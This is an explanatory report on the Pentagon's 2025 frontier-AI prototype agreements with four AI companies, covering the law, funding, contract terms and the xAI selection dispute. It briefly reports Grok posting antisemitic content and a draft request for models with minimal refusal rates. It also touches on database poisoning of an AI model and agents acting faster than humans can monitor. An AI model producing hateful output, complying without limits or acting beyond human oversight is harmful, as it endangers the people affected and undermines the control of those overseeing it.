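# The Pentagon's 2025 AI agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI

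## What the Pentagon announced in July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with four American AI companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to develop military uses of their most advanced models. The Pentagon could pay each company up to $200 million but had not committed to paying that much. The awards were made by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is responsible for bringing AI into the armed forces. CDAO (2025) said their purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". In an agentic workflow, an AI model plans and carries out several steps using software tools.

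Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported the decision the next day for C4ISRNET, a trade publication on military technology, and named all four companies. The Pentagon therefore made this selection in July 2025, and OpenAI had received its agreement a month earlier. On August 31, 2026, officials announced a different step. xAI's and OpenAI's chatbots had joined Google's on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for commercial AI models, as Vincent (2026) reported for the news site DefenseScoop in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. By then, the Pentagon was moving its classified work off Anthropic's models after a dispute over limits on military use, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

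CDAO's July 2025 announcement uses "DoD", but its current pages use "DoW" because a 2025 executive order gave the Department of Defense the additional name "Department of War". Both abbreviations refer to the same institution, as does "the Pentagon".

### The office and the four companies

The Pentagon formed CDAO in 2022 out of four bodies: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the office of the Chief Data Officer, and the program behind Advana, a data analytics platform. CDAO says its mission is to speed up the adoption of data, analytics and AI "from the boardroom to the battlefield", which includes administrative work such as payroll as well as combat. Doug Matty led the office when it made the awards. The Pentagon has since placed it under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, and by late August 2026 Cameron Stanley held Matty's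 old post, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOW CDAO Agencies Enter Top of the Third Inning on AI’s Value*.

Anthropic, based in San Francisco, makes the Claude models, including a set for national security customers called Claude Gov. Google makes Gemini and sells to government through a subsidiary, Google Public Sector. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models that run it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and by late 2026 was a division of his rocket company, SpaceX. Shortly before the award, Grok had drawn criticism for producing antisemitic comments.

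CDAO grouped the four as "frontier AI companies", meaning those that "lead development of the most advanced AI models and technologies". A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. xAI's newest model in July 2025 was Grok 4, and a model that counted as frontier then may not still count as frontier a year later. A "foundation model" is any large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses, whether or not it ranks among the best, although journalists sometimes treat the two terms as synonyms.

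Generality matters for the military because one model can summarize a report, write code and describe a photograph. A buyer can adapt it to a new task without commissioning a new system. Generality also makes the model harder to test, because no one can list in advance everything users will ask it to do.

### What an agentic workflow is

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) explains that a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent acts on an instruction, for example by replying to emails, updating software, or gathering source material and drafting a report.

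An intelligence analyst might need to write a memo about a folder of images. With a chatbot, the analyst would upload each image, ask for a description, and copy the answer into a document before writing the memo. An agent needs only one instruction. It opens the files, describes the images, draws on other data sources it has permission to use, and drafts the memo for the analyst to check. The Pentagon offers staff a tool for building such agents, and the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* gives turning images into memos as an example, along with after-action reports and applications that analyze financial data. Kelly (2026), in *Gemini for Government*, introduced the tool for unclassified work in March 2026, so it was not part of the July 2025 announcement.

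*Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025), a report for a Pentagon-sponsored information center, cites a similar example from logistics, in which agents adjust a supply chain's inventories as demand changes. Such an agent has a standing goal of keeping the right stock in the right place and does not need a person to prompt each adjustment.

Drawing on earlier work on AI agents, Friar and Payne define a system as agentic to the extent that it can take actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified its behavior in advance. The degree depends on how complex its goal and surroundings are, how well it adapts, and how independently it acts. An agent that drafts memos is low on this scale. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project for which the company Scale AI won a prototype contract in March 2025, is higher. Its designers want AI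 to help military planners generate courses of action and rehearse them in simulated war games. The "agentic warfare" that Friar and Payne describe is higher still, with agents that would carry out battlefield tasks or conduct cyber operations, possibly faster than people could monitor.

The vocabulary was new when CDAO adopted it. Friar and Payne, who finished their report in June 2025, date the term's rise to about December 2024, and they found no use of "agentic warfare" when they searched military websites. Their survey was quick because the center limits research on each inquiry to four hours, but other evidence fits their finding that the term was new. *Lost in Definition*, a policy brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, found that AI companies still disagree about what makes a system agentic. Some emphasize that it coordinates tools and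 tasks independently, others that it takes instructions in ordinary language. CSIS recommends that defense agencies record where in a workflow an agent sits and how much authority people have delegated to it. CDAO supplied neither detail in July 2025, so its phrase "agentic AI workflows" could cover anything from drafting paperwork to planning an attack.

### The reasons CDAO gave

CDAO called its method "commercial-first", meaning that the Pentagon would start with products companies had already built for the general market and adapt them. Matty argued that commercially available products would speed up the use of advanced AI in warfighting and in "intelligence, business, and enterprise information systems". "Enterprise" is the Pentagon's word for the systems and administrative functions that serve the whole organization.

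The office also wanted the companies' expertise, and its announcement mentioned both their "technology and talent". It expected the Department to gain experience with frontier AI and the companies to learn what national security customers need. That requires engineers to work with military staff on particular problems, which a software license alone would not provide. This helps explain why CDAO chose agreements to develop prototypes over a simple purchase.

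CDAO's remaining argument was speed. It had issued the awards under its own purchasing authority and presented this as proof that the Pentagon could buy as fast as the technology changes. It added that the four agreements were one of several ways for the Department to access AI models. Some staff could already use commercial models through an Army service, other models were available in the Pentagon's data platforms, and the Department was working with the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency, on wider access.

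Contract documents made public in 2026 confirm that these aims were broad. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, through a lawsuit and reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Under the agreements, the companies were to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The listed applications include warfighting, automated decision-making, logistics and military intelligence.

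### What the companies said

Each company published its own account of its award, and the four accounts differ considerably.

OpenAI (2025) was the first to describe its agreement, on 16 June, when it launched a government sales program called OpenAI for Government. It called the agreement a pilot that would help the Pentagon "transform its administrative operations", with examples including health care for service members and their families, the analysis of program and purchasing data, and "proactive cyber defense". It added that every use had to comply with its usage policies. The Pentagon's contract notice, which DefenseScoop reported the next day, described the award more broadly, as covering national security challenges in "both warfighting and enterprise domains", while OpenAI's statement did not mention warfighting.

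Anthropic described a two-year agreement. Its staff would work with the Pentagon to identify where frontier AI could help most and build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning existing models trained further on the Department's own data. They would also work with defense experts to anticipate how adversaries might use AI, and the two sides would exchange technical findings and performance data. Anthropic said Claude was already running on classified networks through the software company Palantir. It also wrote more about restraint than the other companies did, citing safety testing and "strict usage policies" as reasons Claude suited sensitive work.

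Google's statement focused more on products. In *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, Kelly (2025), a vice president at Google Public Sector, wrote that the Pentagon "may deploy" Google's specialized AI chips, its Agentspace software for building and running agents, and its data centers across the contiguous United States. He expected these to spread agentic AI "across enterprise systems" and noted that the Pentagon had already authorized some of Google's cloud products for classified data. He called Google's products "responsible" but mentioned no rules on their use.

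xAI (2025) used the occasion to launch a line of products for government customers. News reports at the time called it Grok for Government, and the company's page now has the title "xAI for Government". The company offered Grok 4, custom models for national security, and engineers with security clearances who would work alongside customers. It promised models for classified systems "soon". It also announced that any federal agency could now buy its products through the General Services Administration. xAI did not mention usage policies or testing.

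These statements are promotional, and a company that didn't mention limits may still have had them in its contract. The companies also described the work differently. OpenAI wrote about help with health care and purchasing records, while xAI wrote about models built for "specific mission sets" on classified systems.

### What the announcement left out

CDAO did not identify the missions. Albon noted the omission, adding only that the Department had previously expressed interest in using AI for intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection. The closest thing to a list dates from 2024, when CDAO set up a team, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, to speed up generative AI across 15 uses, ranging from command and control to software development and cybersecurity. According to a news item on the website of the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit, "Frontier AI pilots"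 would cover four of the 15, two in warfighting and two in management. The July 2025 awards appear to continue that plan, but CDAO did not say whether the companies would work from the same list.

The office also announced the ceilings without the amounts committed. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), the Pentagon's daily list of awards, published the same day, lists commitments of $1,999,998 each to Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, which by elimination must have held xAI's award. That is about 1 percent of each ceiling. The four ceilings total $800 million, but the Pentagon initially committed about $6 million in all to these three companies.

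The announcement did not address limits on use. CDAO did not say whether the models could help select targets, direct weapons or analyze data about Americans. It also did not say who would prevail if a company's usage policy forbade something the Pentagon wanted to do. OpenAI and Anthropic had both referred to such policies in public, so it was clear from the start that a conflict was possible.

DefenseScoop asked CDAO how it had checked the models before making the awards. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, an unnamed defense official replied that the Department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during the prototype work and was applying "risk management practices", but declined to elaborate. Google, OpenAI and xAI did not respond to the site's questions. Anthropic cited its own safety testing and an international certification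 but gave no details of tests with or for the Pentagon. It also said it does not share its model weights, the numerical values a model acquires in training.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, considered the reply a missed opportunity. He favored experiments with the models but wanted CDAO to commit to working with the companies on testing. He argued that operational use would require both the companies' own test results and the government's ability to run tests itself. He thought access to the weights would have helped, because it lets the government do far more than use the finished model.

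Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, went further, judging that the awards had come too quickly for proper evaluation. She also thought the public test results for the four companies' models would probably fall short of normal defense standards. The official's position has some logic, since a prototype is a way to find out whether something works. But Khlaaf argued that experiments carry risks too, because if a company trains a model further on sensitive military data, an outsider may be able to extract some of that data by studying the model's answers. Anthropic had announced that its work would include this kind of training.

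## How the four firms were chosen and contracted

Each of the four companies signed a prototype other transaction agreement, a legally binding deal that covers prototype development and is exempt from most federal purchasing rules. The name comes from the law, which defines these deals as transactions "other than a contract, grant, or cooperative agreement", but officials and journalists still call them contracts. Using this type of agreement affected who had to approve the awards and how much the public could learn about them. It also gave the companies a possible route to larger orders without further competition.

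### What the law allows

Congress created the current rules in 2015 and has since loosened them several times. They are in *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, section 4022 of title 10, the part of the U.S. Code that covers the armed forces.

Congress added a definition of "prototype" to this section in 2022. It covers a proof of concept, a business process, a demonstration of operational usefulness, and "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", so a prototype need not be a physical object. The July 2025 agreements fit the last category because the companies had already built their models and only the military use was new. A project must also make the Department's personnel more effective or improve its equipment and systems. Until 2022 the wording referred only to military personnel. The broader wording allows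 for tools that civilian staff use for purchasing or payroll.

An agreement has to meet one of four conditions:

- A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part in the project.
- Every significant participant outside the government is a small business or a nontraditional defense contractor.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
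- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the form.

A company qualifies as a "nontraditional defense contractor" if, for at least a year, it has done no work for the Department under the full federal cost accounting standards, which dictate how large contractors record and allocate their costs. A company of any size can qualify, even if it already sells ordinary commercial products to the Pentagon.

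The approvals required depend on the agreement's expected cost, including all options. Between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting activity (the official in charge of the purchasing organization) must find in writing that the agreement meets one of the four conditions, and must also find that this form of agreement "is essential to promoting the success of the prototype project". Above $500 million, the agency's senior procurement executive must make the decision, and must find this form of agreement essential to critical national security objectives. The Department must also notify the defense committees in Congress at least 30 days in advance. Neither official may delegate the decision.

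Each July 2025 agreement has a $200 million ceiling, which puts it in the lower band. A single $800 million agreement with all four companies would have fallen in the upper band and required advance notice to Congress. Nothing in the public record suggests that CDAO divided the work to avoid this requirement, and four companies adapting four different models can reasonably count as four projects. Still, the Department could begin an effort with a combined ceiling of $800 million without giving Congress that notice.

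CDAO also benefited from a lower approval requirement. Congress made the change in December 2024, about six months before OpenAI's award, according to the amendment notes to this section of the U.S. Code. Until then, a $200 million agreement had needed the senior procurement executive's signature. Congress had already doubled the two cost thresholds in 2017, from $50 million and $250 million. Its only change to the section in 2025 corrected the spelling of an official's title, so the text CDAO acted under was in substance the current one.

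The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing, does not govern these agreements. The two sides can therefore negotiate terms that a standard contract would largely fix in advance, such as those on intellectual property and payment. Officials must still use competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable", and the procurement ethics rules, which restrict the leaking of bid information, also apply.

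An agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments must normally let the Comptroller General examine the company's records. The Comptroller General heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. A company is exempt if it has signed no other agreement in the past year that gives a government body audit access. The head of the contracting activity can also waive this requirement, but only after explaining why to Congress and the Comptroller General. Access ends three years after the final payment.

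For a company, the most valuable part of the law may be that the Department can award a follow-on production agreement without holding a new competition. Such an agreement puts the prototype's results into continued or wider use. The Department can award one this way only if it used competitive procedures to choose the companies for the prototype and they completed the work successfully, which the Department decides. Its original request for proposals need not have mentioned production.

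For a follow-on worth more than $100 million, a senior official must find that this form of agreement is essential to critical national security objectives and notify Congress at the time of the award. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, to whom CDAO now reports, is one of the officials who can do this. A competition to build a small prototype can therefore determine who receives much larger orders before anyone knows how well the product works.

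### The order of the awards

OpenAI's agreement began on 16 June 2025. The next day, an unnamed CDAO official said the office would announce partnerships with other frontier AI companies "in the coming weeks", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*. The other three awards followed on 14 July. CDAO had thus planned for several suppliers by the time OpenAI started work, although it had not named them. Some later accounts, including The Intercept's, date all four agreements to July.

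Before the awards, the Pentagon set up a high-level team, Task Force Lima, to examine generative AI. The team studied the subject for almost 18 months before it endorsed further investment (Breaking Defense, 2025).

Each company has its own agreement, and the four are numbered consecutively. HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal contract data, lists OpenAI's in *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012* and Anthropic's in *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*. It lists xAI's in *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590015* under AIQ Phase LLC, which held the award. The notice for Google's agreement, numbered HQ08832590013, is reproduced in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025).

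| Company | Agreement number | Pentagon notice | Ceiling | Committed at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | 16 June 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| Google | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | 14 July 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| Anthropic | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | 14 July 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| xAI (AIQ Phase LLC) | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | 14 July 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
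| Total | | | $800,000,000 | $7,999,992 |

The July 2025 awards were separate agreements, one with each company. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* described them as "individual contracts". The Pentagon often instead gives several companies places on one large contract and has them compete for task orders, each covering a particular piece of work. Because the 2025 agreements were separate, CDAO could extend, amend or end one without affecting the others. This became important in 2026, when its relationship with Anthropic broke down.

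### How CDAO selected the companies

The public record contains little about how CDAO found and compared candidates. The entries for OpenAI, Anthropic and AIQ Phase classify the awards as "competed" and give the method as "program solicitation", which indicates some call for proposals. But they list the number of bidders as "not applicable" and link to no published opportunity, so they don't show how many companies applied, what CDAO asked for or how it ranked the responses.

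The word "competed" matters legally because the Department can lawfully make a later production award without new competition only if it used competitive procedures at the prototype stage. An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the project "is structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement". The database entries don't show whether CDAO held a real contest, which would have given the government some competition for the eventual production work, or used a much weaker process and approached only a handful of companies it already had in mind.

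According to all three entries, the companies qualified through significant participation by a nontraditional contractor, although the entries also classify each company as a large business. They list no funding from outside the government, so the companies did not qualify by sharing the cost.

CDAO said it made the awards under its "organic acquisition authority". In military usage, "organic" means belonging to the unit itself. The phrase most likely means that CDAO used its own contracting office instead of asking the Army or another part of the Department to sign on its behalf. The Pentagon's notices support this reading, since they list CDAO as the contracting activity. However, an Army email address on OpenAI's database entry suggests that Army staff may have handled some of the paperwork.

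Section 4022 names a few officials who may make prototype agreements, such as the directors of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Defense Innovation Unit, and lets the Secretary of Defense designate others. CDAO's chief is not named, and so depends on the Secretary for this authority. With a designation, its own contracting office and the lower approval level that Congress introduced in 2024, CDAO could presumably complete a $200 million agreement without a decision from any other part of the Department.

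### The ceiling and the money committed

The Pentagon's notice gave OpenAI's agreement "a value of $200,000,000" and an estimated completion date of July 2026. That value was a ceiling. At signing, the Department obligated (legally committed) only $1,999,998, from its research and development budget for fiscal 2025.

The Pentagon had therefore committed $1,999,998 of a possible $200,000,000, or 1.0 percent. It could choose to add further work worth up to the remaining $198 million. The proportion was the same for the other three agreements, so the total committed was just under $8 million of a possible $800 million.

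OpenAI's agreement looked unusually short in June 2025, when completion was due in about a year. Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted it with other large Pentagon technology contracts, whose headline sums cover many years and sometimes a decade. That contrast has weakened since an amendment moved the end date in OpenAI's database entry from 15 June 2026 to 15 June 2027. From the outset, Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years, and its database entry has the same term, although the Pentagon's notice listed July 2026 as the estimated completion date. The initial work may have been due after one year of a two-year agreement, but the notices contain no explanation for the difference.

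As of 31 March 2026, more than nine months into OpenAI's agreement, HigherGov still listed only $2.0 million as committed. An amendment had raised the maximum value in its database by one dollar, from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999. The $200 million ceiling appears only in the text of the Pentagon's notice, which HigherGov displays alongside, so someone who relied on the maximum-value field alone would take this for a $2 million project.

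Meanwhile, OpenAI and the Pentagon signed a document on 6 February 2026 that expanded the agreement's scope, and another version on 27 February that allowed use on classified networks, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Perhaps the expansion required no new money, or the Pentagon paid for it through some other agreement. The database could also be incomplete. For instance, it lists Las Vegas as the place of performance, while according to the notice most of the work will take place in and around Washington. HigherGov's entries for Anthropic and AIQ Phase date from August 2025, so they don't show what the Pentagon later spent on those companies.

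In October 2025 U.S. Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, gave OpenAI a one-year agreement for "AI platform training". HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* lists a maximum of $3.5 million, all of it committed. That is about 1.75 times what CDAO had committed to OpenAI, although the CDAO agreement's maximum was 57 times as high.

Small commitments are common in the early stages of a program. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) analyzed federal AI contracts for the Brookings Institution in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* and concluded that the government was still experimenting, even though spending was rising sharply and remained concentrated in the Defense Department. A high ceiling with little money committed suits an experiment, since the Pentagon can expand what works and let the rest lapse. The $200 million ceiling guaranteed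 OpenAI no income beyond the first $2 million, but the companies had other reasons to want it. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security policy and partnerships, said it "reflects the Department's trust in OpenAI".

### The dispute over xAI

xAI's award was the most contentious of the four because it came a week after an episode in which the company's chatbot published antisemitic posts. Grok answers questions in public on X, Musk's social network. After an update on 7 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler in some of its answers, and xAI apologized. The Standard's *Pentagon inks contracts for Musks xAI competitors*, from Hong Kong, noted that this was not the company's first apology for Grok's posts.

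xAI blamed the update to the software around the chatbot and said that the underlying language model was not the cause. The distinction is relevant to a military buyer. The Pentagon would run the model on other systems and with other instructions, so the same fault would not necessarily recur. But the incident also showed that a change around the model could transform its answers almost overnight, and that xAI had released such a change to the public without catching the problem. An organization that planned to use Grok for intelligence or planning would have good reason to ask how the company tested its updates.

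CDAO announced the award on 14 July, and the agreement began the next day. xAI had released Grok 4 only on 9 July, so the office could hardly have tested that version at length before choosing the company. Section 4022 does not require such testing.

Musk's ties to the Trump administration raised a second concern. Earlier in 2025 he had led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the administration set up to cut federal spending. By July he had left the government, and DefenseScoop noted that he had recently fallen out with President Trump over legislation and other issues. The quarrel makes simple favoritism toward Musk less likely, but xAI still had connections in the White House. Fortune (2025) reported that Katie Miller, the wife of Trump's deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller, had gone to work for xAI. On the day of the award she promoted Grok online as the "only truth-seeking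 AI available to the US Government".

In May 2025, before any of the awards, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged the Department to ensure competition in AI contracting as Grok's use in the federal government grew, according to Dawn. A former Pentagon employee later told NBC News that xAI had been a late addition to the group. Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in September 2025 to question its selection.

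At the time of the award, a Defense Department representative told Fortune that the department was "excited to work" with xAI and the other companies and wanted to broaden its experience with frontier AI. The General Services Administration said it was open to any American company that accepted its terms. xAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

The contract records classify the AIQ Phase award as "competed", like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the sums are the same. They do not resolve the argument, because they do not show when xAI submitted a proposal or what CDAO thought of it. A late entry would not be improper in itself, since xAI was a young company whose models had improved quickly, and adding a fourth supplier gave the Pentagon more choice. The public evidence does not establish that Musk or anyone close to him influenced the decision, or that CDAO applied the same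 standard to all four companies.

### The case for and against this kind of agreement

CDAO's main argument for its approach was speed. The public record doesn't include the date of the call for proposals, so we can't tell how long the first award took or whether this form of agreement saved time. The other three awards came four weeks after OpenAI's, which is fast by Pentagon standards. The clearest evidence of speed is that OpenAI and the Pentagon signed two substantial amendments to their agreement within three weeks in February 2026. Such flexibility can also leave too little time for thought. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the later deal, which covered classified networks, as "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept.

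Congress has also wanted other transactions to reach companies that avoid defense work. The reasoning is that software companies may decline government work if they have to rebuild their accounting systems and accept standard terms on intellectual property. The conditions in section 4022 favor nontraditional contractors, and a 2017 law requires the Secretary of Defense to establish a preference for other transactions in research and prototyping programs where the Secretary considers them appropriate.

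That reasoning applies only partly to these four companies. OpenAI and Google had been reluctant because of their own policies, which both changed before the awards. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped its restrictions on weapons and surveillance work in 2025. By July 2025 all four companies were actively seeking government customers. Anthropic said its first federal deployments had begun more than a year earlier, and OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, had joined an Army Reserve unit for technology executives days before his company's award. The Pentagon also seems to have chosen this form of contract for its own reasons and not as a concession to hesitant suppliers, since OpenAI's spokesperson said "DoD requires this type of contract to scope future partnerships". The exemption from cost accounting rules probably made the work cheaper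 and easier to begin, but there is little sign that the companies would have refused it otherwise.

The greatest risk to competition is that a prototype award gives its holder a lasting advantage. The company learns what the Department needs, adapts its model to military data and may then receive production work without bidding again. Losing bidders have limited recourse. GAO hears many of the complaints about ordinary federal contracts but generally does not review how an agency awarded one of these agreements. Companies can try the courts, and one legal database lists three 2025 Court of Federal Claims cases as related to section 4022.

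CDAO reduced this risk by choosing four companies. When the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in early 2026, the Pentagon quickly reached new agreements with the other three, which would have been harder with a single supplier. In May 2026 it announced agreements for classified networks with eight companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). Companies therefore did not need to be among the original four to get later work, though it may have helped.

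The stronger objection to other transaction agreements is that they limit disclosure. Jack Poulson, who investigates military technology contracts, notes that they do not have to appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public site for federal awards, because they fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. He reports that the Trump administration has also been phasing out anonymous access to the main alternative, the Federal Procurement Data System. A neighboring section of the law, available on GovInfo, exempts proposals and confidential business plans from freedom-of-information requests for five years. These documents would show how CDAO compared the candidates, and the government could withhold those for the July 2025 awards until 2030.

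The agreements became public only in part, after The Intercept sued, and the government seemed unsure what it had released. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed to The Intercept that one version of OpenAI's agreement was the signed one. Hours later the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that answer, and after several days said the document was not the final version. The lawyer promised to provide the correct document but could not say when.

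The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, argues that this lack of transparency prevents the public and Congress from meaningfully scrutinizing military AI. It wants the government to balance speed with caution and to test new tools before adopting them. Withholding the number of companies that applied, or the general criteria CDAO used to judge them, is harder to justify than secrecy about operations or a company's trade secrets. Section 4022 does not prevent the office from publishing either the number or the criteria.

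## What the agreements require of each side

The companies must provide the Pentagon with advice, training and forecasts as well as software, and in return they can receive military test data and briefings. These terms come from the four agreements and their amendments. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit to obtain the documents, has posted them online with many passages blacked out. The Intercept published the main clauses describing the work, and these are much more specific than anything CDAO or the companies had announced.

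### The purpose of the prototypes

The stated purpose of the prototypes is to improve military advantage, utility or decision-making. A prototype needs to meet only one of these aims, so the clause hardly narrows what section 4022 allows.

All four agreements include a clause on improving the models. It provides for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models", or repeated rounds of adjustment, in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. OpenAI accepted this wording, although its public statement in June 2025 had described administrative work, health care and cyber defense. "Autonomous systems" can mean an unarmed survey drone, a program that repairs software, or a weapon that selects its own targets, and the published clause doesn't distinguish between them.

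### What the companies provide

Each company must give the Pentagon access to its best large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok. This presumably includes newer models as they come out, but it isn't clear whether it includes unreleased models still in testing.

Company staff also brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform, on current or likely future uses, and on how they expect the technology to develop. Ordinary customers learn what a new model can do when it goes on sale, but advance notice could help the Pentagon decide whether to build a tool now or wait a few months for a model that makes it unnecessary.

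The companies also comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, so that AI can be "delivered and scaled to meet the warfighter's needs". Google's agreement requires it to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI and AI". This gives suppliers a say in their customer's buying plans. The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires contracting officers to look for such conflicts of interest, and lets them bar a company from competing for a contract if it helped write the requirements. That regulation does not govern the July 2025 agreements, so any equivalent protection would have to come from the agreements themselves or from the officials who manage them.

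The companies must also provide training. They give presentations at technical exchange meetings, and Google was to lead several seminars on deploying AI responsibly. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies also join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis and decide what they would do at each stage. The Intercept did not report any scenarios. In a plausible one, an adversary would plant false reports in a database that an AI model searches, and staff would have to work out how they would notice the false reports and who could switch the model off.

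The companies must also provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", the requirement that has drawn the sharpest criticism. This involves predicting what could go wrong with upcoming models and features and thinking up threats that might follow.

| Term | Company |
|---|---|
| Access to the company's best models | All four |
| Two-way information sharing | All four |
| Feedback on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI | All four |
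| Repeated refinement of models | All four |
| Tabletop exercises | All four |
| Risk forecasting and threat ideation | All four |
| Briefings on adversaries' AI tactics and techniques | Google |
| Several seminars on responsible AI | Google |
| Engineers working inside military commands | OpenAI, from 27 February 2026 |

The Google briefings cover the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" and take place in both classified and unclassified settings. The company is supplying something close to intelligence, which governments more often provide to companies. Google has good reason to know the subject, since foreign hackers attack and misuse its products. The other companies may do similar work described in different words. Anthropic, for example, announced in July 2025 that it would help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI.

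Some variation between the agreements was deliberate. In July 2025 an unnamed defense official told DefenseScoop that the Department would "tailor technical approaches based on mission need and industry capabilities". Redactions make it hard to know how far the tailoring went, because a term that seems unique to one company's agreement could be redacted in another's.

### What the Pentagon provides in return

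The Pentagon can give the companies "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases". A benchmark is a set of tasks, usually with known correct answers, that developers use to score a model. Public benchmarks test mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but few resemble the work of a military headquarters. A company testing its model for that work needs examples that only the Department has.

Companies can also receive briefings on military missions and threats, and learn how the Department plans to adopt AI. According to the agreements, the briefings may inform the "development / release of technologies". The Pentagon could therefore influence what a company builds and when it releases it. A company that learned how a foreign military was misusing a capability might delay a feature or add a safeguard. A company might also put more effort into products that the military wants to buy.

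The Pentagon has considerable discretion over what it shares. The agreements permit "appropriate" briefings and list several kinds of information as possibilities, so a company probably could not insist on receiving a particular dataset. The briefings still have commercial value, because a supplier learns early what the Department may want to buy next and competitors outside the program don't get the same briefings.

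### One exchange from start to finish

The agreements expressly allow the Pentagon to share benchmark datasets with the companies. As a hypothetical example, suppose the Pentagon wants a model to summarize reports on ship movements. Its analysts could collect 1,000 reports and list the facts that a good summary of each one must contain. CDAO could then give this dataset to a company.

The company runs its model on the reports and studies the mistakes, which might include confusing two classes of ship or leaving out the time of a sighting. No published clause describes this analysis, but a company could hardly improve the model without it.

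Next, the company refines the model, as all four agreements provide. How it does this has to be inferred. Engineers could change the model's weights by training it further on military examples, as Anthropic announced in 2025 that it planned to do. They could also leave the weights alone and give the model better instructions or a reference library to search. Vincent reported early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models in September 2026, but it isn't public whether those models went through an exchange like this one.

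The Pentagon then has to find out whether the refined model is better. If it tests the model on the same 1,000 reports the company used for training, the model may partly have memorized the answers. For example, it might capture 70 percent of the required facts before training and 95 percent afterward, but only 75 percent on reports it had never seen. The test would then show a gain of 25 percentage points, when the useful gain was only five. The usual solution is for the customer to keep some reports back for a final test, but no published clause requires this.

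It is also unclear who tests the models. A contract document from February 2026 lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI must deliver, which suggests the company would do at least some testing itself. The Intercept obtained the document through its lawsuit, but OpenAI and the Pentagon say it is a draft and deny agreeing to the request in it for models with "minimal refusal rates". The amendment of 27 February has the same heading, but the government has redacted all the text beneath it. Outside the contracts, the defense official promised that the Department would assess the models' opportunities and risks, which is evidence of a separate Pentagon evaluation.

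The word "iterative" in the agreements means the two sides expect to repeat the cycle. The passing score is not public, but it could matter a great deal because a successful prototype can lead to a production agreement without new competition. A company that helps test its own model therefore has a financial interest in the result.

### Whether companies should forecast the risks of their own products

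The Department asks the companies to forecast risks because, according to the agreements, they have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of the next wave of technology. The companies can therefore help the Department understand and reduce the risks of "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features" and avoid "strategic surprise".

A developer can test a model for weeks or months before releasing it, but outsiders can't test it without access. If a new model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, its developer will probably be the first to know. The Pentagon has an interest in hearing about it early, both as a user of the model and as a possible target.

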